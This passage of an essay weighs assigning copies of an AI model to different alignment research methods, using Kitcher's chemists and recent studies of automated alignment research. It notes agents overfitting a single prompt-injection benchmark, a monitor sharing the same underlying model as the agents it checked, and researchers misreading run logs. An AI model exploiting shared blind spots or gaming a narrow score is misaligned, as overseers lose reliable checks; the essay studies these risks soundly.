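Human researchers differ in training, taste and information whether or not anyone plans it. AI research agents mostly differ because someone has given them different prompts, data, tools or underlying models. A coordinator can therefore assign twelve copies of a model to one method and eight to another without offering a prize, waiting for anyone to be convinced, or asking anyone to risk a career on a method that is unlikely to work.

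In the example of Kitcher's chemists, twenty workers who followed their own impressions, with 90% favoring the better method, had a 68.3% chance of success. A coordinator who knew the best split could raise this to 78.5%. Suppose that copies of one model, unlike the chemists, might share a blind spot that would ruin the work on both methods. Twenty coordinated copies would still do better than the uncoordinated chemists if the chance of such a blind spot were below 13%. Copies are also cheap, so the field could run more of them. Without the blind spot, 200 copies would have a 90% chance of success, so they would do better than the chemists if the chance of the blind spot were below about 24%. Above that, the field should prefer the chemists, even though they are badly divided between the two methods.

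Nobody seems to have measured that chance for alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors in automated research will be correlated because the agents share weights, training processes and data. People who treat many agreeing results as independent evidence can then wrongly conclude that a system is safe, even when no single result is wrong. The paper acknowledges that human researchers share biases too.

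Assigning the agents different methods doesn't help if they all pursue the same flawed measure of success. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, and scored the team on a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. A blind spot could also affect the checking, since the agents and the monitor that approved their code both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The program that sorted their jailbreak methods into families ran on it too.

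Using different models for some of the agents and for the monitor might reduce these risks, but neither study compared mixed teams with teams of copies. The studies also didn't compare how varied people's and agents' ideas were when both could test and revise them. The evidence from alignment research itself comes from problems with a quick numerical score, and an agenda such as agent foundations has no comparable score.

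If the alignment researcher assigns copies of a model to B, she will have to keep checking that they are still working on it, which may take some effort. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact. It reports that each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled code submissions, and that researchers who read the logs often came away with the wrong impression.
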